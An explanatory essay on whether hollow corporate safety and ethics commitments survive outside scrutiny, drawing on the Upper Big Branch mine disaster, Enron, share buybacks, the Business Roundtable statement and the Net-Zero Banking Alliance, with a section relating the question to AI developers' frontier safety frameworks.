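# Do ceremonial safety structures collapse under scrutiny or persist?

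## What makes a safety structure ceremonial

Companies in hazardous or contested industries publish safety policies, codes of conduct and pledges, and appoint officers to oversee them. Some of these commitments govern what employees do each day. Others change very little and survive mainly because they win approval from customers, investors, regulators and the public. Organisation scholars call this second kind ceremonial, a usage that goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977). Their paper *Institutionalized Organizations* argued that organisations adopt many programmes for legitimacy and keep them separate from the actual work. Scholars disagree about what happens to such commitments when outsiders examine them closely. The disagreement now matters in practice because the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety policies of their own.

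### A safety programme in a coal mine

Massey Energy, the largest coal producer in Appalachia in 2010, ran its mines under a programme called S-1, for "safety first", while production was P-2. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, testified that he had devised S-1 himself after watching Ford's television commercials about quality. On April 5, 2010, an explosion in Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. About six weeks later, in May, Blankenship told a US Senate subcommittee that other safety programmes relied too heavily on slogans and signs. Soon afterwards, he wrote to a senator that Massey's programme had more than 120 rules and equipment enhancements that went beyond the law.

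The Governor's Independent Investigative Panel, which reported on the disaster in May 2011, examined how S-1 had worked at that mine and called the programme "window dressing". Massey had stopped keeping its list of mines that complied with S-1. A former safety director testified that no mine had earned the certification during his long tenure. A miner with 34 years' experience knew what S-1 and P-2 stood for, but when investigators asked whether Massey managed the mine that way, he answered, "That's slogans." A purchasing agent who had worked there for 15 years did not know that a handbook existed. The forms that foremen filled in every shift timed shuttle cars and roof bolting in seconds, but had no line for how much rock dust, the inert powder that keeps coal dust from exploding, had been spread.

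The panel accepted that the reflective clothing, metatarsal boots and seat belts Blankenship had cited were good practices, but these measures did nothing about the ventilation, coal dust and worn machinery that caused the explosion. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration found that the company also tried to hide those conditions from inspectors. Managers kept two sets of books, and the internal set recorded hazards missing from the one that inspectors read. Staff on the surface warned crews underground when an inspector arrived.

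### The vocabulary

A ceremonial structure is a policy, office or pledge that an organisation keeps mainly for the approval it earns, and that has little effect on daily work. The definition includes both motive and effect, and the effect is much easier to observe. A company may adopt a policy for show that its staff then take seriously, or adopt one sincerely and never carry it out. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressures let policy and practice diverge in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unintended. A policy with little effect is therefore weak evidence that a company is dishonest. Massey's second set of books is much stronger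 evidence, but few cases include anything like it.

Decoupling is the gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. Schnyder (2018), in *Investigating New Types of 'Decoupling'*, complains that scholars use the word both for a firm that ignores its own policy and for a firm that ignores the law, often within the same study. Massey did both, and the difference matters because the law was enforced through inspectors and penalties, while S-1 had only Massey to enforce it.

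Means-ends decoupling is harder to spot because people carry out the policy as written, but it still fails to serve its stated purpose. Schnyder's example is a company that appoints more independent directors to its board, as its policy requires, without gaining better control over its managers. Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that this gap has become more common than plain non-implementation and does more damage. Organisations add internal structure to monitor activities whose results nobody can measure, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their core goals.

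Closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between practice and results. *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) makes this argument about voluntary sustainability standards, such as those behind labels for timber, fish or coffee. To stop firms from signing up and doing nothing, the designers of a standard write concrete, uniform rules that an outsider can check. But uniform rules fit badly where many causes interact and local conditions differ, so even when firms comply faithfully, the forest or fishery may gain little.

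Recoupling is the process by which a policy once ignored comes to govern practice. De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) examined it in Dutch hospitals. Regulation required the hospitals to have management systems for patient safety, but some did not adequately control their risks. A researcher who visited one of those hospitals only once could record the gap between policy and practice but could not tell whether it was closing.

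### Exposure is one thing and sanction another

Exposure means public evidence that someone is not keeping a commitment. A sanction is a penalty for the breach, such as a fine, expulsion from a scheme or the loss of a contract. At the Upper Big Branch mine, exposure and sanction came years apart.

A safety programme that promises more than the law requires is not in force in a mine that keeps breaking the law. Federal inspectors had already exposed the violations at Upper Big Branch. In 2009 they wrote 515 citations and orders there, 48 of which ordered miners out of parts of the mine, according to the Governor's Independent Investigative Panel. Proposed penalties for 2009 and early 2010 came to nearly $1.1 million, but a proposed penalty costs a company nothing until it pays, and Massey's vice president for safety reportedly told her staff about one violation, "Don't worry, we'll litigate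 it away." MSHA also had a stronger sanction, a declared "pattern of violation", after which any further serious violation within 90 days would clear miners from the affected area. In December 2007 it warned Upper Big Branch that it might make this declaration. Serious violations fell, then rose again in 2009, and MSHA did not use the power against any mine in the country until April 2011.

The large costs came after the deaths. In 2011 Alpha Natural Resources, which had taken over Massey, reached a $209 million agreement with the Department of Justice: $80 million for mine safety, $48 million for a research trust, $46.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead, and up to $34.8 million in penalties. In April 2016 a court sentenced Blankenship to a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia, the charge was conspiracy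 to willfully violate mine health and safety standards, which were federal law. No prosecutor charged anyone with breaking S-1, and in an industry without such a law, breaking a voluntary pledge may carry no sanction.

Scrutiny, meaning any outside examination of a commitment, varies in how close the examiner gets to the work and what the examiner can do about it. Reporters and campaigners can embarrass a company but have no right to enter its premises. Raters score many companies at once, largely from documents and questionnaires. Private auditors visit sites and check them against a code, and the company or its customer usually pays for the audit. A binding contract gives another party, such as a trade union or a buyer, the right to enforce the promise. Government inspectors can enter without the company's consent. Fines and court judgments can make the company pay for what an examination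 finds.

These kinds of scrutiny have different effects. Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofits' survey answers about their management practices with about five million words from their websites. Evaluation restrained embellishment, but what organisations said still often differed from what they did, and ratings led some to play down practices they had.

Even an official with full powers may examine only the paperwork. BP's June 2009 plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico ran to 582 pages. It listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife and named as an expert a professor who had died in 2005, as the Associated Press reported in *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* during the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The federal government had approved the plan, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* by PEER, an American environmental watchdog group.

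### Four ways it can end

After scrutiny, a company with a hollow commitment can leave the text in place and go on as before, withdraw the commitment, reword it so that existing or planned conduct satisfies it, or change its conduct to fulfil the commitment.

Real cases don't always fit neatly into one of these outcomes. Massey kept the slogan but dropped the list of compliant mines, which might have shown the gap between policy and practice. This still counts as kept but hollow. Different clauses of the same policy can also have different outcomes. Rewriting is the hardest to judge because companies also have good reasons to amend a rule, such as finding that it requires a useless test. An observer needs both versions of the text and a record of conduct at each date to see whether the wording moved closer to what the company was already doing. Fulfilment needs a second check, because a company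 can do everything it promised without achieving the promise's purpose.

### How researchers test for hollowness

Few commitments ever get an inquiry like MSHA's, with 269 people interviewed and some 88,000 pages of documents. To judge many companies at once, researchers compare firms that adopted a commitment with similar firms that did not, before and after the date of adoption. The estimated effect is the change among adopters minus the change among non-adopters:

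effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

The subtraction is needed because firms choose whether to sign. The figures below are invented and represent average tonnes of a pollutant per firm per year.

| Who signs the code | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner firms | Signers | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| | Non-signers | 80 | 75 | −5 |
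| Dirtier firms | Signers | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| | Non-signers | 40 | 35 | −5 |

In the case where cleaner firms sign, signers end the period at 35 tonnes and non-signers at 75. Someone who compares only those figures may conclude that the code cut pollution by more than half, while someone who follows only the signers would credit it with a cut of 5 tonnes. But non-signers also fell by 5 tonnes, perhaps because cleaner equipment became cheaper for everyone, so the code's estimated effect is −5 − (−5) = 0. Signers pollute less because they were already cleaner when they signed.

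Comparing only final pollution levels can also make an effective code look ceremonial. If dirtier firms sign, perhaps because they need the good name more, their pollution might fall from 80 tonnes to 65 while that of non-signers falls from 40 to 35. The signers still pollute more at the end, but the code has cut their pollution by 10 tonnes, the difference between the two declines, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

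The comparison depends heavily on that proviso. A firm at 80 tonnes may have cheap cuts available that a firm at 40 made years ago, so the better comparison is with non-signers that also started near 80. Even then, a firm may sign the code because it has already ordered a cleaner furnace and knows its emissions are about to drop. Researchers check whether the two groups were moving together in the several years before anyone signed, which helps, but this check can't detect a furnace on order.

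Studies of sustainability standards may disagree partly because of selection. Wijen cites some that found benefits, some that found modest benefits, and others that found no correlation or a negative correlation with performance. He attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of tracing causes and results in an opaque field, but also notes the concern that standards attract poor performers.

Schnyder followed firms' practices over several years in four European countries that had adopted laws to protect minority shareholders. He found gaps between law and practice but no means-ends decoupling. His results differed markedly from those of earlier studies, which looked at a single date, and he thinks the longer period may explain the difference.

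Counting audits or training sessions can show whether a company carries out its safety policy, but only results, such as injuries or emissions, can show whether the policy works. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers should shift their attention from implementation to results. But results are useful only if they are reported accurately. Blankenship credited Massey's safety programme with a 90 percent fall in the rate of lost-time accidents. MSHA's audit after the explosion found that Upper Big Branch had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported.

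### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Usually, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would make severe harm much easier. One of Anthropic's, for example, was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests whether its models are near the threshold. If they are, the policy requires a safeguard, such as tighter security against theft of the model or stronger barriers to misuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the twelve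 set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Such a framework could be ceremonial, since the developer typically writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the safeguard is good enough, and could do all three without ever delaying a product. It could also be carried out in full and miss the danger it was written for. But a threshold with a named consequence can also constrain the developer. If staff must build a safeguard before a model ships, the policy affects their daily work, which S-1 seldom did. METR's count covers what the documents contain, not whether developers follow them, and a rulebook with 120 entries would also have done well on such a count. Better evidence is what a developer does when a model reaches a threshold and the safeguard is not ready.

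## The view that ceremonial structures persist

If a hollow policy wins approval, a company has little reason to give it up, and the people who approve of it may have little reason to check. In their 1977 paper, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan based the case for persistence largely on schools, hospitals and public agencies, whose results are hard to measure.

### How the arrangement holds together

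Modern societies treat some departments, professions and procedures as signs of a well-run organisation, whether or not anyone has shown that they work. Meyer and Rowan call these taken-for-granted beliefs "myths", which may or may not be true. A workplace needs safety rules and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. A firm may commission economic analyses that no one reads, and if its plans fail, the managers can show investors that they followed prudent procedures.

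Adopting the approved forms therefore benefits an organisation whether or not it does the work well. The forms make loans, donations and contracts easier to get. An organisation without them looks careless and may face higher insurance premiums and greater legal liability.

But ceremonial structures get in the way of the work. General rules don't suit every case, so a bus company has to serve a required route with hardly any passengers, and a teacher has to use a mandated curriculum that doesn't suit the class. The rules also conflict with one another because they come from different professions and authorities. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a drawback in each. An organisation that rejects the structures loses support. One that follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from the outside world will disappoint its staff and clients. Admitting that the rules don't fit the work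 discredits the organisation, and so does promising reform, since that implies the present structure is bad.

Decoupling avoids all four problems. The organisation keeps the approved structure but lets people work by their own judgement. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results, so hospitals "treat, not cure" their patients. Closer supervision would only document the gap between the approved structure and the actual work. Massey's shift forms, which had no line for rock dust, fit this description well.

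Such an organisation can still run smoothly because staff and outsiders assume that people are doing their jobs in good faith, and they overlook what doesn't fit. Employees solve problems informally and often work hard at it. Meyer and Rowan say this confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may even draw out people's best efforts. Later researchers have seen some neglected policies come to govern how people work.

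Inspection threatens ceremonial structures because it signals distrust and may uncover problems, so managers keep it rare or reduce it to a ritual. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments help them by accepting credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan argue that relying on a category, such as "accredited", gives these outsiders more stability and certainty than inspecting would. A trustee who accepts a school's accreditation can cite it if anyone complains. Inspecting the school might reveal that it is failing, and the trustee would then have to act and explain the earlier approvals. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that the US federal government evaluated social programmes it only partly controlled, but usually did not evaluate the ones it ran entirely.

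The theory applies most strongly where nobody can easily judge an organization's output, so ceremonial structures should last longest there. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated.

Meyer and Rowan wrote that organisations avoid evaluation and inspection because these undermine the ceremony. They did not claim that ceremonial structures can withstand any amount of scrutiny. They explained why close scrutiny is rare, but wrote much less about what happens when it occurs.

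### After a failure

In the 1990s, audits were spreading through British hospitals, schools, universities and police forces. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, observed in a newspaper article, *Besieged by number-crunchers*, that auditing is largely unharmed by its own failures. His examples were the bank BCCI and the business empire of the publisher Robert Maxwell, both of which collapsed amid fraud that their auditors had not stopped. Few people asked whether auditing worked, and the usual response was to call for more of it.

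Power thought that audits add to the distrust that creates demand for them. Heavily audited teachers learn to satisfy the auditor, which then looks like a reason to distrust them and justifies another audit. The argument is plausible, but he offered little systematic evidence. In *The audit society*, a reconsideration of his own book on the subject, Power (2000) accepted that many of the claims needed more empirical support, particularly from outside Britain. His examples also show only that a practice can survive, since BCCI and the Maxwell companies themselves did not.

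Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied a setting where scrutiny can strengthen a ceremonial structure. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, and employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* (2011) that these structures first became symbols of compliance inside organisations and then shaped what judges took compliance to mean. They call this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help define what it requires.

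When an employee sues for discrimination, the employer produces its policy and complaints procedure, and the judge may count their existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether the procedure protects anyone. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman studied a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Act and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such structures. Some of that difference may arise because judges who already find the employee's case weak mention the policy as one more reason to dismiss it. Still, if Edelman is right, a lawsuit can improve the standing of a company's ceremonial policy, a possibility that also matters for AI laws that adopt developers' own frameworks.

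Voluntary standards can offer similar protection before any case reaches a court. *Where Is the Accountability in International Accountability Standards?* (2011) describes a "credibility cover," in which the legitimacy a company gains by signing a standard may shield it from closer scrutiny and so help it continue the conduct the standard was meant to discourage.

### Buybacks that companies announced and did not finish

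These arguments are mostly about mechanisms, but Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, tracked a large group of companies to measure how far they carried out one policy, the share buyback. In a buyback plan, the board authorises the company to repurchase up to a stated number of its own shares, returning cash to shareholders. In the 1980s investors wanted proof that managers were not wasting cash on empire-building, and share prices tended to rise when a company announced a buyback. But the plans set no date for the purchases, so managers could gain investors' approval and keep the cash.

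The sample was 412 large and medium-sized US companies, with data for 1985 to 1991. They adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, against 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares a company bought each year by the number still available under its plan:

completion in a year = shares bought that year ÷ shares available under the plan that year

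The average was 9 percent. If a company bought 9 percent of what remained every year for five years, it would end with 0.91⁵, or about 62 percent, of the authorised shares unbought. This rough estimate is close to the averages of 57 to 61 percent that Westphal and Zajac give for the unbought share under companies' earlier plans and at firms with which they shared directors. Those averages combine finished, partly finished and untouched plans, so they don't show how many companies bought nothing. Westphal and Zajac did report how many long-term incentive plans went unused. Companies had adopted these plans supposedly to tie chief executives' pay to performance, but 54 percent of them led to no grants.

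Companies completed less of their buybacks when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured that power with an index of four factors: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined since the chief executive took over, whether the same person chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. After statistical controls, a one-point rise in the index, about one standard deviation, went with a yearly completion rate 0.4 percentage points lower, against an average of 9 percent. Westphal and Zajac describe such internal politics as a strong predictor, but the effect looks modest.

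The habit also spread between companies. A company tended to leave its buybacks unfinished if its directors sat on the boards of other firms that had done so. In the model, the difference is about two percentage points a year between a company whose directors had seen only completed plans and one whose directors had seen only untouched plans.

Pension funds, banks and other institutional investors had the most money at stake and the best means of checking, yet companies in which they held more stock completed less of their buyback plans. This relationship loses statistical significance in the fullest version of the model. In a companion study, Westphal and Zajac found no sign that the market as a whole marked down new announcements as unfinished plans accumulated. Investors were not necessarily naive, since someone who doubts a buyback can still profit from the announcement if other people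 believe it.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of persistence under scrutiny. First, a buyback plan only permits a company to buy shares, so one that stops halfway has not strictly broken a promise, and it may have found a better use for the money. Second, hardly anyone was accusing these companies of anything. Westphal and Zajac point out that finance research of the period had not considered that companies might leave the plans unfulfilled. Their results are good evidence that a hollow policy can last for years while nobody is examining it, but much weaker evidence that it can last after the press exposes it.

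### Ethics codes after Enron

Enron, the Houston energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, is a major case of exposure. It had a 64-page code of ethics, but its board waived the code's rule on conflicts of interest so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Those partnerships helped hide the company's losses.

Congress still encouraged companies to adopt codes of ethics. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to disclose whether they had a code for their senior financial officers and, if not, to explain why. A company could lawfully go without one but had to disclose this, so the law now imposed part of the penalty for omission that Meyer and Rowan had described. Although Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts, the Act also required additional auditing of companies' financial controls,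 much as Power would have expected.

Congress kept the kind of code that had failed at Enron, but one clause fits the persistence view less well because it addressed how that code had failed. Companies also had to disclose promptly any waiver of the code for those officers, so a board that waived its code, as Enron's had, would have to announce it.

Researchers disagree about whether codes of conduct change behavior. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz, two business ethics scholars, reviewed the empirical studies in 2008 and found that some showed codes worked while others showed no effect. They blamed the conflicting results on differing definitions, weak data and methods, and a lack of theory. Codes spread and survived, as the persistence view predicts, but if some of them work, survival alone can't show that a code is merely ceremonial.

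### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its earlier statements had put shareholders first. In the new one, 181 chief executives also committed to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, then both at Harvard Law School, asked who at each company had approved the decision to sign. Nearly all the companies that answered said their boards had not. Chief executives rarely make a major change of direction without their boards' approval, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the signatories did not expect to change much. They also found that most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first.

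The signatories' side replied that the old wording had been out of date and that the new statement described how they already ran their companies, so it needed no board vote. They may well have been sincere, but they conceded the main point, because if the statement only described existing conduct, signing it committed nobody to anything new. On that account, the new statement was a case of rewriting.

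The companies' later conduct is better evidence than who approved the signature. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor, and his co-author compared signatories with other firms, and Columbia Business School reports that they saw no improvement in the signatories' practices after signing. The signatories also relied more on government subsidies and were more likely to disagree with proxy advisers' recommendations on shareholder proposals, but those two findings show little about how a company treats its workers or suppliers. The lack of change after signing is stronger evidence, and it is what one would expect from both the critics' account and the signatories' own.

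### When outsiders want different things

Shareholders can press a company directly by filing a proposal for a vote at its annual meeting. *Competing Voices, Persistent Gaps* (2025), in the journal *Business & Society*, examines whether gaps between policy and practice on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters arise and last when activists with different orientations press the same firm. Meyer and Rowan gave a reason to suspect that they would, since they identified inconsistent outside demands as one cause of decoupling.

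Bams, van der Kroft and Maas (2026), in *Heterogeneous stakeholder pressure*, tested a closely related idea on 785 yearly observations of US firms. They measured how concentrated the shareholder proposals a firm received each year were by topic, using the sum of each topic's squared share. If a firm receives four proposals and all are about climate, the index is 1. If two are about climate and two about working conditions, it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and if all four topics differ, it is 0.25. They did the same for the kinds of shareholder who filed, such as unions, religious bodies and pension funds. They then used 156 indicators to sort firms into three groups: those whose social and environmental results matched their policies, those with many policies and few results, and those with a moderate amount of both. They placed Chevron, an energy company, in the second group.

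More scattered demands led to less real change. A one-standard-deviation increase in the spread, whether across topics or across kinds of shareholder, lowered the proportion of firms adopting substantive measures by about 7.5 percentage points. Because activists might scatter their demands on companies that are already laggards, Bams and colleagues also used waves of proposals to isolate the effect of the pressure itself, and the results support the same reading. They argue that money and managers' attention are limited, every demand calls for some answer, and a policy document is the answer that requires the least of both. The effect was weaker when shareholders filed jointly, so the amount of scrutiny may matter less than whether the people applying it want the same thing.

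Other research is more favorable to shareholder pressure. The University of Hamburg's *New Paper* (2025) reports a study by Timo Busch and three co-authors, which found that firms improved their ESG scores and reduced their carbon intensity in the years after a proposal, even if shareholders voted it down or the filer withdrew it. A summary of research on climate proposals by the asset manager Mirova reports that two years after a proposal, the targeted firms' environmental ratings had risen by nearly 20 percent, while their carbon output had barely changed. Both findings can be true. Carbon intensity usually means emissions per unit of sales or output, so a growing company can lower it while emitting as much as before. A rating may respond to new policies and disclosures as well as to emissions. Total emissions are the better measure of whether a climate commitment is hollow, and the small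 change in them fits the persistence view fairly well.

### Withdrawal

Companies do sometimes withdraw a commitment, which is hard to explain under this theory. According to Meyer and Rowan, an organisation that rejects the ceremony gives up an important source of resources and stability. An organisation that can keep a policy and ignore it should never need to give these up.

Ceremonial structures may persist partly because their audience changes. *Why Shareholder Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (2026) describes an earlier hope that investors who own a slice of the whole market would press each company to limit the harm it does to other companies, since they own those too. In the United States that pressure has weakened. According to Morningstar's *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (2025), 22 percent fewer ESG proposals reached a vote in the 2025 season, and average support for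 environmental and social proposals fell from 20 to 16 percent. Corporate Knights' *Shareholder activists are changing tactics for promoting sustainability* counts 184 filings in 2026, 47 percent fewer than the year before, and attributes the fall to political hostility. The 2025 drop in the number of votes followed new guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, so it reflects a change in the rules as well as in opinion.

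A weaker audience explains why companies would stop adopting such policies or neglect the ones they have. It doesn't explain why a company would publicly withdraw a policy that it could leave on its website at almost no expense. For a company to do that, keeping the policy must have become a greater burden than dropping it, and Meyer and Rowan's account doesn't allow for this.

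## The view that they are abandoned when they become costly

Economists would expect a company to keep a hollow policy as long as keeping it costs less than the alternatives. If the company publicly withdraws the policy, some cost must have changed, and explaining the withdrawal means identifying which one.

### Four costs

Each of the four possible outcomes for a hollow commitment has its own cost. Carrying on as before costs p × L on average, where p is the chance that someone catches the company and L is the penalty if they do, such as a fine, lost customers or bad publicity. Fulfilling the promise costs c. Withdrawing it costs w, mostly in lost approval, though some companies have let emissions targets vanish with little notice. Rewriting it costs r, which is often less than w because the company still has a policy to show. The company picks the smallest of the four:

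p × L (stay hollow), c (fulfil), w (withdraw), r (rewrite)

Suppose, for illustration, that fulfilling the promise costs c = 10, withdrawing it costs w = 6, rewriting it costs r = 4, and L = 40. If p is 0.05, staying hollow costs pL = 2, so the company does nothing. Once p passes 0.1, rewriting is cheaper. At p = 0.5, staying hollow costs 20, but the company still doesn't fulfil the promise because it can rewrite it for 4. It would fulfil the promise only if withdrawing and rewriting both cost more than 10.

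Closer scrutiny may therefore change a company's wording but not its conduct, as when some AI developers weakened their promises to pause. It may also change neither. If L were 3 instead of 40, the company would keep its hollow policy even if it were certain of being caught.

All this assumes that outsiders like the promise and object only when the company breaks it. Some may object to the promise itself, and then leaving it in place harms the company whether or not it keeps its word. The last row of the table adds this harm, set at 8, to every option except withdrawal.

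| Situation | Stay hollow | Fulfil | Withdraw | Rewrite | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders seldom catch the company (p = 0.05) | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Stay hollow |
| Outsiders often catch it (p = 0.5) | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | Rewrite |
| As above, but both ways out cost more | 20 | 10 | 15 | 12 | Fulfil |
| Outsiders seldom catch it, but opponents attack the promise itself | 10 | 18 | 6 | 12 | Withdraw |

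In the last row the company withdraws although nobody has caught it breaking its word.

Anyone who already knows the outcome can choose costs that make the model produce it. The model also treats a company as a single person weighing costs and leaves out employees who believe in the policy. A fair test needs a case in which each cost changed at a different, known date, and the largest climate alliance in banking comes fairly close.

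### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

On April 21, 2021, the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative brought together 43 banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, launched an umbrella group for the whole financial sector on the same day.

Each bank's chief executive signed a statement committing the bank to bring the greenhouse gas emissions from its lending and investment into line with net zero by 2050, meaning any remaining emissions would be balanced by removals. According to UNEP FI, each bank had 18 months to set targets for 2030 and 2050, beginning with the most polluting sectors in its portfolio, and then had to publish its emissions and progress every year.

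The penalty for failure was small. The alliance could remove a bank that did not report, but Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) point out in *Business as Usual* that it was unclear whether a bank that missed its targets would face any sanction. Any bank could also withdraw at any time.

The alliance's membership grew to 144 banks in three years. UNEP FI (2024) reported that 97 percent of the 122 banks whose first deadline had passed had set targets, so formal compliance was high. In April 2024 members tightened the rules and extended them from loans to capital markets business, such as underwriting bonds and shares. The new capital markets targets were due to take effect on November 1, 2025, according to the trade publication Sustainable Investor, but the alliance no longer existed by then.

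The large departures began after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Six of the biggest American banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, left between late December and early January, and Canada's largest banks followed within weeks (ESG Dive, 2025). In January 2025, BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, also left a sister group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. The initiative then suspended its activities and later removed the 2050 target date from its framework.

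On April 15, 2025, the remaining banks approved looser rules. More than 80 percent of members voted and 90 percent of the votes were in favour (Furness, 2025, *Net Zero Banking Alliance drops 1.5 target*), so at least 72 percent of the whole membership backed the change. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* compares the two texts. The 2024 rules said that banks "shall" set a 2050 target consistent with 1.5°C of warming, and a bank that did not had to explain why. The new rules say that banks "should" set a target that supports net zero and the goals of the Paris Agreement. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left on the day of the vote and called the new rules "watered down".

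Banks kept leaving after the rules were loosened. HSBC, Barclays and the Swiss bank UBS left that summer. On August 27 the alliance paused its work and asked members to vote on its future, and on October 3, 2025, it closed. Any bank may still use its guidance, and the current version no longer mentions the alliance or its signatories.

### Whether members changed their lending

Sastry and colleagues tested whether the pledge changed what banks did. They used the European Central Bank's credit registry, which records loans to a firm once its total credit from a bank exceeds €25,000, and combined it with data on the banks' lending worldwide. They needed the worldwide data because in 2018 less than a quarter of euro-area banks' lending to mining, a category that includes coal, oil and gas, went to borrowers inside the euro area.

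Member banks were larger than others and lent more to polluting sectors to begin with. Sastry and colleagues therefore added a third difference, between a bank's targeted sectors and its other sectors, to the usual before-and-after comparison of adopters with non-adopters.

effect = (members' change in targeted sectors − members' change in other sectors) − (non-members' change in targeted sectors − non-members' change in other sectors)

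The estimate provides no evidence that member banks were withdrawing from targeted sectors. The 95 percent confidence interval rules out a cut of more than 2.6 percent in those sectors, or more than 4.0 percent in mining. Members did not charge polluters higher interest or expand their financing of renewable power projects faster than other banks did.

Many banks say they would rather stay with a polluting client and press it to change. Sastry and colleagues looked for this as well, and found that firms borrowing from member banks were no more likely to adopt a validated climate target and did not reduce the emissions they must report under the EU's carbon trading system.

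In an early draft, Sastry and colleagues wrote that members had reduced credit to targeted sectors by about 20 percent. That fall disappears when members are compared with non-members, and in the later version they wrote that members did not reduce credit to those sectors. The comparison also helps explain a 2024 finding by the campaign group BankTrack that most banks with targets were reporting lower financed emissions, since banks outside the alliance may have been making similar cuts.

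Members gained 0.6 points out of 10 on their ESG rating from MSCI, a large ratings company, by the early draft's estimate. They got this approval without changing their lending, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

The economist Omar Rachedi (2025) raised several doubts about the study at a Bank of Spain conference. In his discussion slides, which share the study's title, *Business as Usual*, he notes that members had roughly ten times the assets of other banks, and that many events after 2018 affected large and small banks differently. He also found the number of member banks in the analysis unclear. His most interesting objection is that lending to mining fell as a share of the total at both groups of banks, so perhaps everyone was cutting back and the non-members didn't advertise it. That would make the pledge redundant, which is less damning than calling the members' conduct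 a sham.

Evidence from poorer countries is more favourable. *Walking the Talk?* (2025) draws on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed climate initiatives had stronger green lending practices than other banks, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. But banks that already had such practices may be more likely to sign. For the European members, the lending study is the better guide. However, it covers only the first years of a pledge that runs to 2050, and loans to fossil fuel projects often last 10 to 25 years.

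### Exposure or political pressure

Even if the pledge was mostly hollow, the timing suggests that the alliance did not collapse because people found out. A coalition of campaign groups attacked the pledge the day after its launch, in BankTrack's *New bank climate initiative fails to grasp urgent need to end finance* (2021), yet membership more than tripled over the next three years. The Japan Times (2024) reported the results of the lending study in April 2024, eight months before the large exits began. That study covered European banks, but the American banks left first.

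The political pressure fits the dates much better. US Republican officials had been warning financial firms that belonging to climate alliances might be illegal and could lose them state business. In June 2024 House Republicans accused investors of "decarbonization collusion". The American banks left within about two months of the election, before the new president took office. Members of the insurers' alliance had made a similar promise but came under this pressure sooner. That alliance lost more than half its members after state attorneys general made antitrust allegations in May 2023, and it closed in 2024.

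These opponents accused the banks of keeping their promise. In the opinion article *Wall Street's Dirty Secret*, Isaac (2026) calls the alliance a "climate cartel" that spent four years pressing banks to cut off American energy producers. The lending study found no such cutoff in Europe, though it cannot settle what American banks did. In New Zealand, a farmers' federation made a similar complaint about five banks, but the competition regulator investigated and found that they had made their own decisions (Scoop, *ComCom Finds No Evidence Of Cartel Behaviour In Banks' Involvement*). However, an accusation of collusion starts from the agreement itself, so a bank that had signed and then done nothing still faced a legal risk.

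Levy and Kaplan (2025), who studied the alliances closely, put less weight on politics. Their article in The Conversation, *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, draws on interviews with more than 80 executives at financial institutions, activist organisations and oil and gas companies. They accept that the backlash was intense but think the banks "didn't need much of a push". They say most institutions had joined because of pressure from peers, investors, activists and regulators, and few did so because they feared climate-related losses. Meanwhile, fossil fuels stayed profitable. European banks that cut their lending lost the business to competitors, and loans to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024.

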